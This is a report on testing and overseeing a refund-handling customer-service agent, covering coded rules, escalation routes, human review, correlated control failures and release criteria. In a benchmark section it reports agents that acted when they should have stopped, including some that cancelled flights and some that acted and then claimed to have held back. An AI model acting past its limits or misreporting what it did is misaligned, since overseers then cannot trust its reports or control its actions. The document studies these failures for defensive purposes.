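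**Replay of recorded calls.** The shop can test new rules on last month's tool calls, using the order records from the time of each call. The replay needs no model, and Yu and colleagues' rules took about three microseconds per call. Yu and colleagues replayed calls from successful runs to find rules that would have blocked them. One policy told a phone company's agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model that wrote the rules had reversed this, forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue. In the replay, that rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition, applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, blocked none of 44 calls and was worth keeping.

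Replay provides little evidence about tools that the agent seldom uses. One airline rule covered a tool with no calls in the successful runs, and another tool had only six calls. The recordings also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The shop should have staff read a sample of the payments that a new rule would have blocked, since some of those payments may have been wrong.

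**Proofs about the rules.** Suppose the shop has one rule that the agent must pay claims for faulty goods without a review if they arrive within 14 days of delivery. Another sends a customer's second refund of the day to staff. Let *d* be the days since delivery and *r* the refunds already paid that day. The rules conflict on a claim for faulty goods if some values satisfy

*d* ≤ 14 and *r* ≥ 1

A program called a solver can search for such values. One answer is *d* = 4 and *r* = 1. If the shop limits the first rule to cases where *r* = 0, no solution remains, which proves that the two rules can't conflict in this way for any claim, tested or not. Yu and colleagues cite work by Mondl and others that translates agents' instructions into Cedar, a policy language with an analyser that looks for rules that conflict or have no effect.

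Two rules can also block each other without contradicting each other. If an order lookup requires a confirmed identity, and confirming the identity requires an order lookup, the agent can do neither. Yu and colleagues' software checks for this fault one rule at a time, so it would accept both rules.

*Soteria* (2026) applies proof to an agent's plan before any of it runs. Its software checks that every tool call meets the tool's conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policy. For a call to tool *a* with inputs *v*, it has to prove

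Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*ₐ(*v*)

Σ(*s*) is what the earlier steps have established, *g* is the condition for taking this branch of the plan, and *P*ₐ(*v*) is what the tool requires. If the payment tool requires the amount to be no more than the price paid, a plan passes if it checks this before paying or if an earlier step already ensures it, and fails otherwise.

A proof that code matches a formal specification will not catch a misreading of the policy in that specification. *interwhen* (2026) describes a model that writes code to check the refund method before an agent cancels an order. The model also writes a formal specification of the policy and a proof that the code matches the specification. The model may misread the policy when it writes the specification, so a person who knows the policy has to read the specification.

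### Fixed workflows or free agents

Developers disagree about whether to fix the sequence of steps and use a model inside them, or to let an agent choose its own steps and put rules around it. Park and colleagues argue for fixed structure. An agent with a single prompt has to carry every instruction at once, and long prompts make it slower and less accurate. They compared the two designs on 161 conversations with 2,100 turns:

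| Model and design | Right tool and inputs | Right format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, workflow graph | 88.8% | 96.4% |
| Kakao's model, single prompt | 74.4% | 65.5% |
| Kakao's model, workflow graph | 79.0% | 95.1% |
| Kakao's model, workflow graph and further training | 89.0% | 98.7% |

The graph improved format far more than it improved the choice of action. The comparison may also favour the graph, because people produced the reference answers by correcting drafts from a prototype that used the same graph. The models are older, and current ones may follow a long prompt better.

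The argument for a free agent is that customers change topic unpredictably. Someone may ask about a kettle, remember a late parcel, and then decide to exchange the kettle. A fixed workflow needs a route for each turn or has to hand the case over. A free agent can adapt, and Yu and colleagues' airline results suggest that putting rules around it need not reduce the number of tasks it completes. Their chat results show that the approach can fail badly when the rules don't suit the work. Neither study compared a workflow graph with a free agent under coded rules, so the dispute remains open.

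The designs can also be combined. Kakao's graph starts with a general chat step, where the model can answer freely or choose a route to a specialised step. The shop could likewise leave the conversation open and fix only the path from identity check to payment, which is short and the same for nearly every refund. It would still need the payment rule, because a workflow graph can run the steps in the right order and still send the wrong amount.

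By Chow's rule, requests that fit no route should go to staff rather than an unconstrained agent if the agent would get more than 5% of them wrong.

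## Escalation paths for cases outside the expected boundaries

Sending a refund request to staff prevents a wrong payment only if the person who receives it has the time and information to decide it properly. An escalation path has to specify what triggers the handoff, who receives the case, how soon they must act, and what happens to the money in the meantime.

### What starts a transfer

Simulation and replay help the shop design the escalation path before launch. Six of the 13 scenarios in its simulation set should end in a hand-over, so running them tests both the decision to transfer and the transfer itself. In replay, staff can mark the recorded requests they would have wanted to see, which adds kinds of case that nobody thought to invent. Both methods can also reveal needless transfers, which Nubank measured in simulation while developing its card agent.

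Once the workflow is live, a guardrail flag, a confidence score below 95%, a refused tool call or a customer's request for a person can start a transfer. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that combines these signals. The model proposes a transfer, and coded rules decide whether to make it, using running counts of the customer's requests for a person and the agent's clarifying questions, so that a single word doesn't trigger a transfer. The shop could use such rules to hold back a transfer that the model proposes, but they shouldn't hold back one that the customer requests.

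### How reliably agents stop or ask for help

The agent can also decide for itself to ask a person. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 database and programming tasks. In each task, annotators had removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential facts, and the agent usually had to start work before it could notice these problems. It could then question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that targeted one of them.

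| Model | Gaps asked about, database tasks | Gaps asked about, programming tasks | Database tasks completed | Same, with all facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 23.5% | 5.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 27.0% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 36.2% | 35.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 34.6% | 39.3% | 90.7% |

The completion rates are low partly because of the test's design. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and the researchers had excluded tasks that models could pass by guessing. The first two columns are more useful to the shop. In the database tasks, even the best model failed to ask about nearly two in five gaps, and almost half of the questions it asked addressed no gap.

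Agents also carry on when they should stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acted or always refused would get no pair fully right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask.

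Conflicting evidence was the hardest kind of problem, with agents getting an average of 28% of pairs fully right. One example is the shop's scenario in which the receipt shows $60 and the order lookup shows $84. When the problem emerged only during the work, the agents that failed had seen it in a tool result and continued anyway 74% of the time. They were no more careful when an action would change stored records.

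The agent went ahead in 19.7% of the runs that called for restraint. In 17.8%, it stopped without telling anyone why, which would leave a real customer waiting. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Language models wrote the tasks, but people who checked 100 pairs judged at least 94% of them well designed.

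Agents can do better in a narrow job. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. Its developers report that more than 90% of its hand-overs were necessary and that it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed it. The shop might get similar results, but it would still need other triggers for the cases its agent missed.

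Models also differ in how readily they escalate when told how accurate their predictions are likely to be. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this with eight mostly small models, which could either act on a prediction or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the stated accuracy exceeded about 53%, while GPT-5-nano waited for about 91%. At the shop's costs the right cut-off is 95%, so both would act too readily.

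Stating the costs helped when the model could also reason before choosing. When a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini's share of right choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model trained on worked examples made the right choice almost every time, but only because the prompt contained the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. Nobody can supply that figure for a live refund claim, so the shop should trigger transfers from outside the agent and treat the agent's own requests for help as a supplement. It should also repeat its escalation tests whenever it changes the model, because the number of transfers could change even if accuracy doesn't.

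### Where each case goes

The shop might set up these routes:

| Trigger | Destination | Deadline | Safe default until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders fit the message, or none does | The customer, asked once, then refund staff | Seven days for the customer's answer | Keep the claim open, pay nothing |
| Guardrail flag or confidence below 95% | Refund staff | One working day | Neither pay nor refuse |
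| Claims in one case total $200 or more | Senior refund staff | One working day | Hold the new payment |
| Receipt and order record disagree on the price | Refund staff with access to the accounts | One working day | Pay nothing |
| Payment confirmation lost | Payments team | One hour | Block further payments for the item |
| Order database unavailable | Engineer on call | 30 minutes | Record new claims, decide none |
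| Goods from another seller | Staff who handle those sellers | Two working days | Make no decision under the shop's own policy |
| Customer asks for a person | Live support | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one working day | Stop the agent from deciding the claim |

Holding the money is safe for a few hours or days. After a month, the customer with a cracked kettle has effectively been refused, so a missed deadline should alert a manager.

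Escalation routes use four kinds of response. Stopping makes sense when nobody can decide well yet, such as when the order database is down. Asking the customer works when she has the missing fact and no reason to misstate it. She can say which of two kettles she means, but the shop shouldn't rely on her answer about who cracked the lid. In limited handling, the agent does the safe part of the work, such as collecting the photo, and leaves the decision to staff. A full transfer hands the whole conversation to a person.

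An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, suggests that a full transfer works better if it comes early. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent on routine chats and take over when necessary. Those chats became shorter, but customers rated them substantially lower.

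Workers maintained service quality when software transferred a chat because the agent couldn't solve the problem, but they did worse when it transferred a chat because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats they sent fewer messages and did less to find information and offer solutions. When workers chose to step in before the customer became frustrated, their effort and ratings fell less. Alibaba randomised who worked with the agent, but not which chats people took over or when, so frustrated customers may have had harder problems. Still, the shop loses little by transferring a case after the agent's second failed attempt instead of waiting for an angry message.

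### What the reviewer receives

Suppose the shop has sent a $60 refund but the confirmation was lost. If the reviewer sees only the customer's complaint that no money has arrived, she will probably pay again. The case therefore has to arrive with its current state, the actions already taken and the reason for the transfer:

| Information | In this case |
|---|---|
| State | Messages and photo, the order as the agent saw it, the refund policy in force |
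| Actions already taken | Order looked up at 14:01, $60 refund sent at 14:02, customer told to expect it |
| Reason for transfer | The payment tool returned no confirmation |
| Open question | Did the bank receive the payment? |

Software should compile this from the log of tool calls, not from the agent's own account.

In call centres, a worker can make a warm transfer, staying on the line to introduce the customer and the problem, or a cold transfer, passing the customer on without an introduction. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models this choice and finds that the better option depends on the type of problem, whether other customers are waiting and whether an expert is free. Cold transfers save the first worker's time, but that hardly matters when the first worker is a program, so a business has little reason to make customers explain their problem again.

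### A thousand reviews a month

Each month the guardrail flags 434 decisions, and 800 decisions score below the confidence threshold. The two groups share 234 cases, which leaves 434 + 800 − 234 = 1,000 reviews. At six minutes each, they take 100 hours and cost $4,000. These totals exclude transfers that customers request or that other rules in the table trigger.

The reviews cover 264 of the 300 wrong decisions. These are very unevenly spread:

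| What triggered the review | Cases | Wrong decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail and low confidence | 234 | 216 | 92% |
| Guardrail only | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Low confidence only | 566 | 24 | 4% |

Reviewing the last group costs $2,264 and can save at most $1,920. The 95% threshold saved more than it cost when it was the only control, but a case that the guardrail has passed is less likely to be wrong, so the shop could use a lower threshold for those cases. It might reasonably keep reviewing the whole group for the first few months, until it has measured these shares on live cases.

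The shop needs more than 100 hours of staff time, because cases arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, one reviewer works at a time and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

*w* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

Here *s* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of staff time in use. With 120 hours available, *ρ* is 0.83 and a case waits 30 minutes of working time. If the load grows by 15%, *ρ* rises to 0.96 and the wait grows to well over two hours.

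### When the queue outgrows the staff

Now suppose the shop cuts its claim period from 30 days to 14 and sends every claim made between day 15 and day 30 to a person until it has retested the confidence threshold. If this adds 1,000 cases a month, staff have 200 hours of work and only 120 hours to do it. They finish 1,200 reviews and leave 800 undone. By the end of the month, a new case waits about 20 days, although the deadline is one working day.

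Staff could clear the queue by spending 3.6 minutes on each case instead of six, but they would probably miss more errors. Paying every overdue claim would be worse, especially once customers noticed. The shop can instead let the agent's decision stand on the 566 cases with low confidence and no guardrail flag, where a review costs more than it saves. That leaves 1,434 reviews, which staff could finish with about 23 hours of overtime.

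The lasting solution is to have ordinary code work out which claim period applies from the purchase date in the order record, so that most of the extra cases no longer need a person. Before launch, the shop can prepare for extra cases by setting the queue length at which someone must act and deciding which reviews to drop first. It should also give refund staff advance notice of any policy change.

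### How well reviewers catch errors

If reviewers miss a quarter of the 264 wrong decisions sent to them, 66 errors get through, at a cost of $5,280 a month. If reviewers also overturned 2% of the 736 correct decisions, they would add about 15 errors.

The quarter is an assumption, and reviewers might do worse. People who check a machine's output tend to accept it even when there is evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems the machine did not flag. A refund reviewer could make an error of omission by checking the amount the guardrail flagged and overlooking that another seller supplied the kettle.

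The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

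About 30% of the suggestions the radiologists saw were wrong, close to the 26% in the shop's review queue. But the radiologists had been given a reason to trust the system, whereas refund staff know that a case reached them because something looked doubtful. Refund staff should therefore do better than the radiologists, though nobody has tested this in a refund queue.

Other studies found much smaller effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive caused much of the bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were experts doing a familiar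 task.

The design of the review screen seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the shop's staff can approve a refund with one click but must fill in a form to overturn it, they will approve more bad refunds.

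Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. For the shop, a link to the photo and the relevant policy clause is probably more useful than the agent's argument for paying.

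Having people decide before they see the machine's answer has better support, and the same paper cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The study measured automation bias at 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are far below the radiologists' error rates, but the tasks and measures differ too much to attribute the gap to the order alone.

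The shop can apply this to the hand-over by showing the reviewer the state, the actions already taken and the reason for the transfer, then revealing the agent's proposal after she records her decision. If her decision differs from the proposal, she reviews the case again. This adds time to each review, so the shop might start with the cases that triggered both controls.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold considers only how likely the agent is to be right. Learning to defer also considers who would take over, and sends the case to whoever is likely to do better. With *p*, *C* and *H* as in Chow's rule and *e*ⱼ for reviewer *j*'s chance of error, the system should choose the reviewer with the lowest *e*ⱼ and transfer the case if

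*pH* > *C* + *e*ⱼ*H*

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of error on a claim about an electrical fault, for an expected loss of $8. A reviewer who knows appliances gets 2% of such claims wrong, so transferring the claim to her costs $5.60 ($4 for the transfer plus $1.60 in expected loss), and the agent should transfer it. Transferring it to a reviewer who gets 8% wrong would cost $10.40, so the agent should decide the claim itself.

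*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compared a learned router with a simple rule that kept cases where the model was at least 50% confident and sent the rest to a random expert. On a set of labelled images, the experts that the learned router chose were substantially more accurate, partly because the researchers had made each expert good at different images, so there was a lot to gain from choosing well. If all reviewers are equally good at everything, learning to defer reduces to an ordinary confidence threshold.

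The method also requires each person's error rate on each kind of case. With five reviewers and six kinds of request, the shop has 30 rates to estimate. Measuring each rate to within about five percentage points takes roughly 140 decisions with known right answers, or 4,200 in all. A second opinion on each decision would cost $16,800 in total.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to reduce this by training a model on a few of each expert's decisions, then using it to generate the missing labels. The results came close to those with full data. But the experts were simulated, and each was always right on some categories and always wrong on the rest. Real reviewers are much harder to predict from a few examples. A fixed rule that sends electrical faults to the person who knows appliances would give the shop much of the benefit without any training data.

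### Cases that trigger nothing

A wrong refund for another seller's goods can pass the confidence threshold, the guardrail and the coded rules. The escalation route in the table then never starts, because nothing identifies the goods as another seller's.

Out-of-distribution detection methods identify unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news that receives a recipe. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. One common approach converts each request into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers, and measures the distance from a new request to the nearest past ones. The shop could flag any request further away than 99% of past requests were, which would send about 100 ordinary requests a month to staff.

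These methods have serious limits. Language models are trained on such varied text that the line between familiar and unfamiliar text is blurred, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. The shop can partly avoid this problem by comparing new requests with the ones it has tested, not with the model's training data. Developers also rarely have unfamiliar examples for building a detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), Abbas, Azmat and colleagues used a language model to generate some, which greatly reduced false alarms across nine pairs of text collections, in some cases to zero. But like invented test scenarios, these examples can miss situations nobody imagined.

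None of this would help with the other sellers' goods, because the change is in the business, and customers describe a cracked kettle in the same words whoever sold it. A better check compares each product code with the catalogue from when the shop last tested the workflow, and sends claims on newer products to staff until someone has confirmed which policy applies. It needs only a few lines of code, but catches only the kinds of change somebody thought to check for.

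**Random audits** can catch new kinds of cases that no one predicted. If a new kind of case makes up 0.5% of automatic decisions, or about 45 requests a month, a monthly audit of 200 decisions has a 63% chance of including at least one. Three months of these audits raise the chance to 95%, but by then the agent could have made about 135 wrong decisions. Auditing 600 decisions in the first month would give the same 95% chance two months earlier. The shop should audit most heavily just after a launch or a policy change.

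The auditor must also be able to recognise the error. An auditor who applies the shop's own return policy to a kettle sold by another seller will mark the mistaken refund as correct. Auditors need access to the original order page and the freedom to question the policy.

Customers can report problems that no control detects, if they can reach someone. They will complain when the agent refuses a valid claim, but hardly anyone will report a $60 payment they weren't owed. Complaints are therefore a good way to find wrong refusals, but random audits are needed to find wrong payments.

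Offering to connect a customer to a person is not enough if the transfer fails. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, a consumer column, describes a woman who contacted PayPal after hackers emptied her account. The automated assistant offered four times to connect her to a person, and she typed "Yes" each time, but it never connected her.

Some governments now require companies to provide this route. California enacted such a law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). From January 2027 it will apply to businesses that serve Californian customers and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that they must offer a simple way to request a person during business hours. They must also make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes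 or offer an appointment within one business day. Fines are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones.

Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, reports that Spain has barred large companies from relying only on automated customer service. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a right to communicate with a person, as Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports, but the European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* adds that companies could keep their chatbots as long as existing customers with an unsolved problem can reach staff. The refund shop may be too small for California's law to apply, but the law's deadlines are a sensible starting point.

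### Testing the path before launch

The shop can test the escalation path with seeded cases, which are invented or recorded requests that staff have already marked as needing a person or not. Pairs of similar cases work well because they expose both missed escalations and unnecessary ones. In one pair, the receipt shows $60 for the kettle in both cases, but the order record shows $60 in the first and $84 in the second. Only the second case should go to staff, because its amounts don't match.

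The grader needs labels that distinguish a correct transfer from a failed task. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) includes "appropriately transferred" and "appropriately out of scope" alongside success and failure. *SCOPE* (2026) separates whether a transfer was warranted from whether it took place. It doesn't count giving the customer a phone number as a transfer, which is a sensible standard for the shop too.

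*SCOPE* then combines the two answers into one verdict, but the shop should count missed and needless transfers separately because they have different consequences. Suppose it runs 100 pairs, and eight of the cases that need a person never reach one, while five of the others reach one needlessly. Overall, 93.5% of the results are right. If the agent also transferred 5% of the 9,000 ordinary requests it now handles alone each month, staff would have 450 more reviews, which would take 45 hours. The shop should examine each of the eight missed cases, since one might be a wrong refund and another a customer stuck in a loop. Even if the test had found no misses, the true miss rate could be up to 3% by the rule of three.

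A seeded case passes only if it reaches a person who can act on it. The shop should send some cases at night and at the weekend, some while the queue software is down, and 100 at once to see whether the deadlines are still met. For each case, it must check that no payment went out before the transfer, that the reviewer received the full record and that the customer got an answer. Every case must use a test order so that a reviewer's approval moves no real money.

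The same approach can measure how often reviewers catch errors. The shop tells staff that the queue will sometimes contain test cases, then adds 40 decisions it knows are wrong. If staff catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from about 59% to 87%. Across that range, staff would miss between 34 and 108 of the 264 wrong decisions each month.

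## Whether the combined techniques justify a release

The argument for launching the refund workflow has six premises:

1. The test cases resemble the requests that will arrive after launch.
2. The graders detect the failures that matter.
3. The guardrail, the confidence threshold and the coded rules catch most of the remaining errors.
4. These controls fail on different cases.
5. Staff decide escalated cases well.
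6. The shop launches the same system that it tested.

If one premise is weak, the rest may still support a narrower release, such as one in which staff approve every payment.

### Tests, graders and controls

Every test case comes from the past or from someone's imagination, and the launch itself may change what customers ask for. But the test results only need to stay valid until audits of live decisions can reveal a change, not for the whole year, and a small first release limits the losses until then. Suppose requests about other sellers' goods grow to 5% of the total, the agent gets them all wrong and no control detects the errors. This costs $40,000 a month if the new version handles all 10,000 requests, but $2,000 if it handles 500.

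In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested a model as a grader by using its answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated models more accurate than itself, so a shop that upgrades its agent but keeps its old grader could reject a real improvement. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the grader against known correct answers separately for each model it grades. The shop would therefore need new staff labels whenever it changes the agent's model.

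The 80% catch rates for the shop's guardrail and threshold are assumptions, and real checks can do much worse on hard cases, as the outside test of Anthropic's auto mode showed. Before launch, the shop can test its controls on errors its own agent has made. The coded rules limit the size of any wrong payment that gets through.

### Why controls fail together

The guardrail misses 60 of the 300 wrong decisions. In the shop's figures, the confidence threshold catches 80% of errors in general but only 40% of those 60, because both controls tend to fail on the same cases. That leaves 36 wrong decisions, compared with 12 if the threshold had caught 80% of them.

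This can happen even if neither control influences the other. Suppose 100 of the 300 errors are false claims with convincing photos, and the other 200 are easy to spot. Each control catches all the easy ones and misses 60% of the hard ones at random. Each then misses 60 errors in total, and 36 get past both. If θ is the chance that a control misses a particular error, the average chance that two such controls both miss it is

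E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two miss rates gives E[θ]², which is 4% here, or 12 errors. Variance in how hard the errors are to catch adds another 8%, or 24 errors. This addition is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch. A third control with the same weakness would leave about 22 errors, although multiplying the three miss rates gives two or three.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result. If the versions fail independently, the chance that several fail at once is tiny. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.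 They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

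Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so attending different universities did not prevent shared faults. The programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

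The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

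Language models seem to share errors in much the same way. In one of Kim and colleagues' data sets, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by only about two percentage points in that data set and seven in a larger one. Buying the guardrail from a different supplier may therefore help less than the shop expects.

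Two more recent studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

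The shop can directly measure how far its own controls overlap, which results from exam questions and forecasts can't show. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Similarly, the shop can take the errors that at least one control misses and calculate the share that both miss. This share is 36 of 84, or 43%, at the assumed overlap, and would be 12 of 108, or 11%, if the controls were independent. The shop's sample of 500 risky requests contained about 105 wrong decisions. Both controls should miss about 13 of them at the assumed overlap and about four if they are independent, so even this sample is large enough to distinguish the two cases.

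Giving the guardrail different evidence, such as past claims, should reduce the overlap. But if the order record is wrong, the agent, the guardrail, the payment rule and the reviewer may all fail together.

### The errors that remain

Staff are the last control, and the shop assumes that they miss a quarter of the errors they receive. The monthly totals are then:

| | If the controls were independent | With the assumed overlap |
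|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 300 | 300 |
| Missed by both controls | 12 | 36 |
| Sent to staff | 288 | 264 |
| Missed by staff | 72 | 66 |
| Errors that take effect | 84 | 102 |

The 102 errors cost $8,160 a month and the reviews cost $4,000, a total of $12,160, compared with $24,000 without these controls. Correct decisions that staff overturn would add about $1,200.

More of the remaining errors come from staff than from the overlap. If staff missed only one error in ten, 62 errors would take effect, whereas making the controls fully independent would still leave 84. For ordinary refunds, the shop should therefore improve its reviews before it buys another guardrail. A busy team might miss half the errors, however. The shop can find out only by measuring, which it can do by adding known wrong decisions to the queue, including on its busiest days.

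The overlap matters much more for severe failures, because the shop is relying on several unlikely misses not happening together. A simple coded block on excessive refunds is better protection in those cases.

### Launching the version that passed

A colleague can edit the agent's instructions in a minute, and a supplier can change a model without changing its name. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that ties the test evidence to one version of the agent and records a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. They also want the infrastructure to check for the certificate, so that an agent without one can't run. The shop could have its payment system accept refund requests only from a version whose instructions, model, tools, policy text and thresholds match the approved ones. That would not detect a model changed under the same name, so the shop can also run a few dozen labelled requests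 every day and look for a shift in the results.

The shop should write its release criteria before the final test, because a team that has already seen the results can usually find a reason to accept them. It might require:

- no more than 18 wrong outcomes among 1,350 recent requests, after staff review
- no severe failures in those requests or in the simulations
- a pass on every boundary test of the payment rule
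- every test escalation reaching a person before its deadline.

A workflow that gets 1.02% of requests wrong, as in the table, would stay within the limit of 18 errors about nine times in ten. A workflow with a true error rate of 2% would do so at most one time in 20. Labelling the 1,350 requests costs $5,400. Ruling out an error rate of 1.5% would require about 4,700 requests and cost $18,800. Finding no severe failures in 1,350 requests rules out only severe-failure rates above about 0.2%, by the rule of three.

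Somebody will eventually want to launch a version that narrowly fails. The shop should name one manager from outside the team that built the workflow who can allow this, and require a written reason and an expiry date. A conditional approval might limit the version to claims under $50, but nobody should be able to waive the payment rule.

A release might start with 5% of customers. Choosing customers instead of individual requests keeps one person from dealing with two versions in the same week. Software can automatically return new requests to the previous version if it detects a second payment for one item, a jump in tool errors, or more than 15% of cases going to staff when the shop expected 10%. The first launch has no previous version, so requests go back to staff.

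Automatic rollback doesn't recover money already paid, so the shop needs a list of every refund the new version made. It also can't respond to ordinary wrong decisions, which look the same as right ones in the logs. Among 500 requests, the shop should expect about five wrong outcomes, or ten if the true error rate has doubled, and random variation could easily make the two rates hard to tell apart. A small release works well for finding frequent or obvious faults, but the shop needs labelled samples to measure the error rate.

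Later changes require some of the tests again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model | All simulations, replay of labelled requests, the confidence threshold, the overlap between controls, the escalation tests |
| Prompt | All simulations, replay of labelled requests, a check of the threshold on the same requests |
| Tool | Boundary tests, injected faults, a test of every route by which money can leave, the imitation tools themselves |
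| Policy | Labels on affected cases, coded rules, the guardrail's written policy, the threshold, staff instructions |
| Guardrail or threshold | Catch and false-alarm rates, the overlap, the expected load on staff |

Running all these checks is reasonable even for a one-sentence change to the prompt, because the simulations and the replay are largely automatic and staff have to read only the cases in which the decision changed.

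### A near miss at a bank

Tuan and Sanyal report a real fault that the techniques can be checked against. A sanctions-screening agent at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches after a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The misses caused no loss because the agent was in shadow running. Tuan and Sanyal's account of the case is the only one.

| Technique | Would it have caught the fault? |
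|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes, with an accented name from the sanctions list among the scenarios. The simulation check did flag the rule. |
| Production replay | Only if the records contained a known match, which few customers would be |
| Guardrail | Only if it saw the original spelling. Given the converted name, it would have had the same bad input as the agent. |
| Confidence threshold | Probably not, because a search that finds nothing looks like a clear result |
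| Deterministic constraint | A rule requiring a completed search would have passed. The faulty name rule was itself deterministic. |
| Escalation | No, because nothing would have triggered it |

The fault shows how one bad input can defeat several controls at once. A second search that matches names by a different method would have been a better safeguard than a second model reading the first search's result. If the two searches disagreed, the case could go to a person. A test containing a few accented names from the list would also have exposed the fault, but only if someone had thought to include them.

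### What regulators ask for

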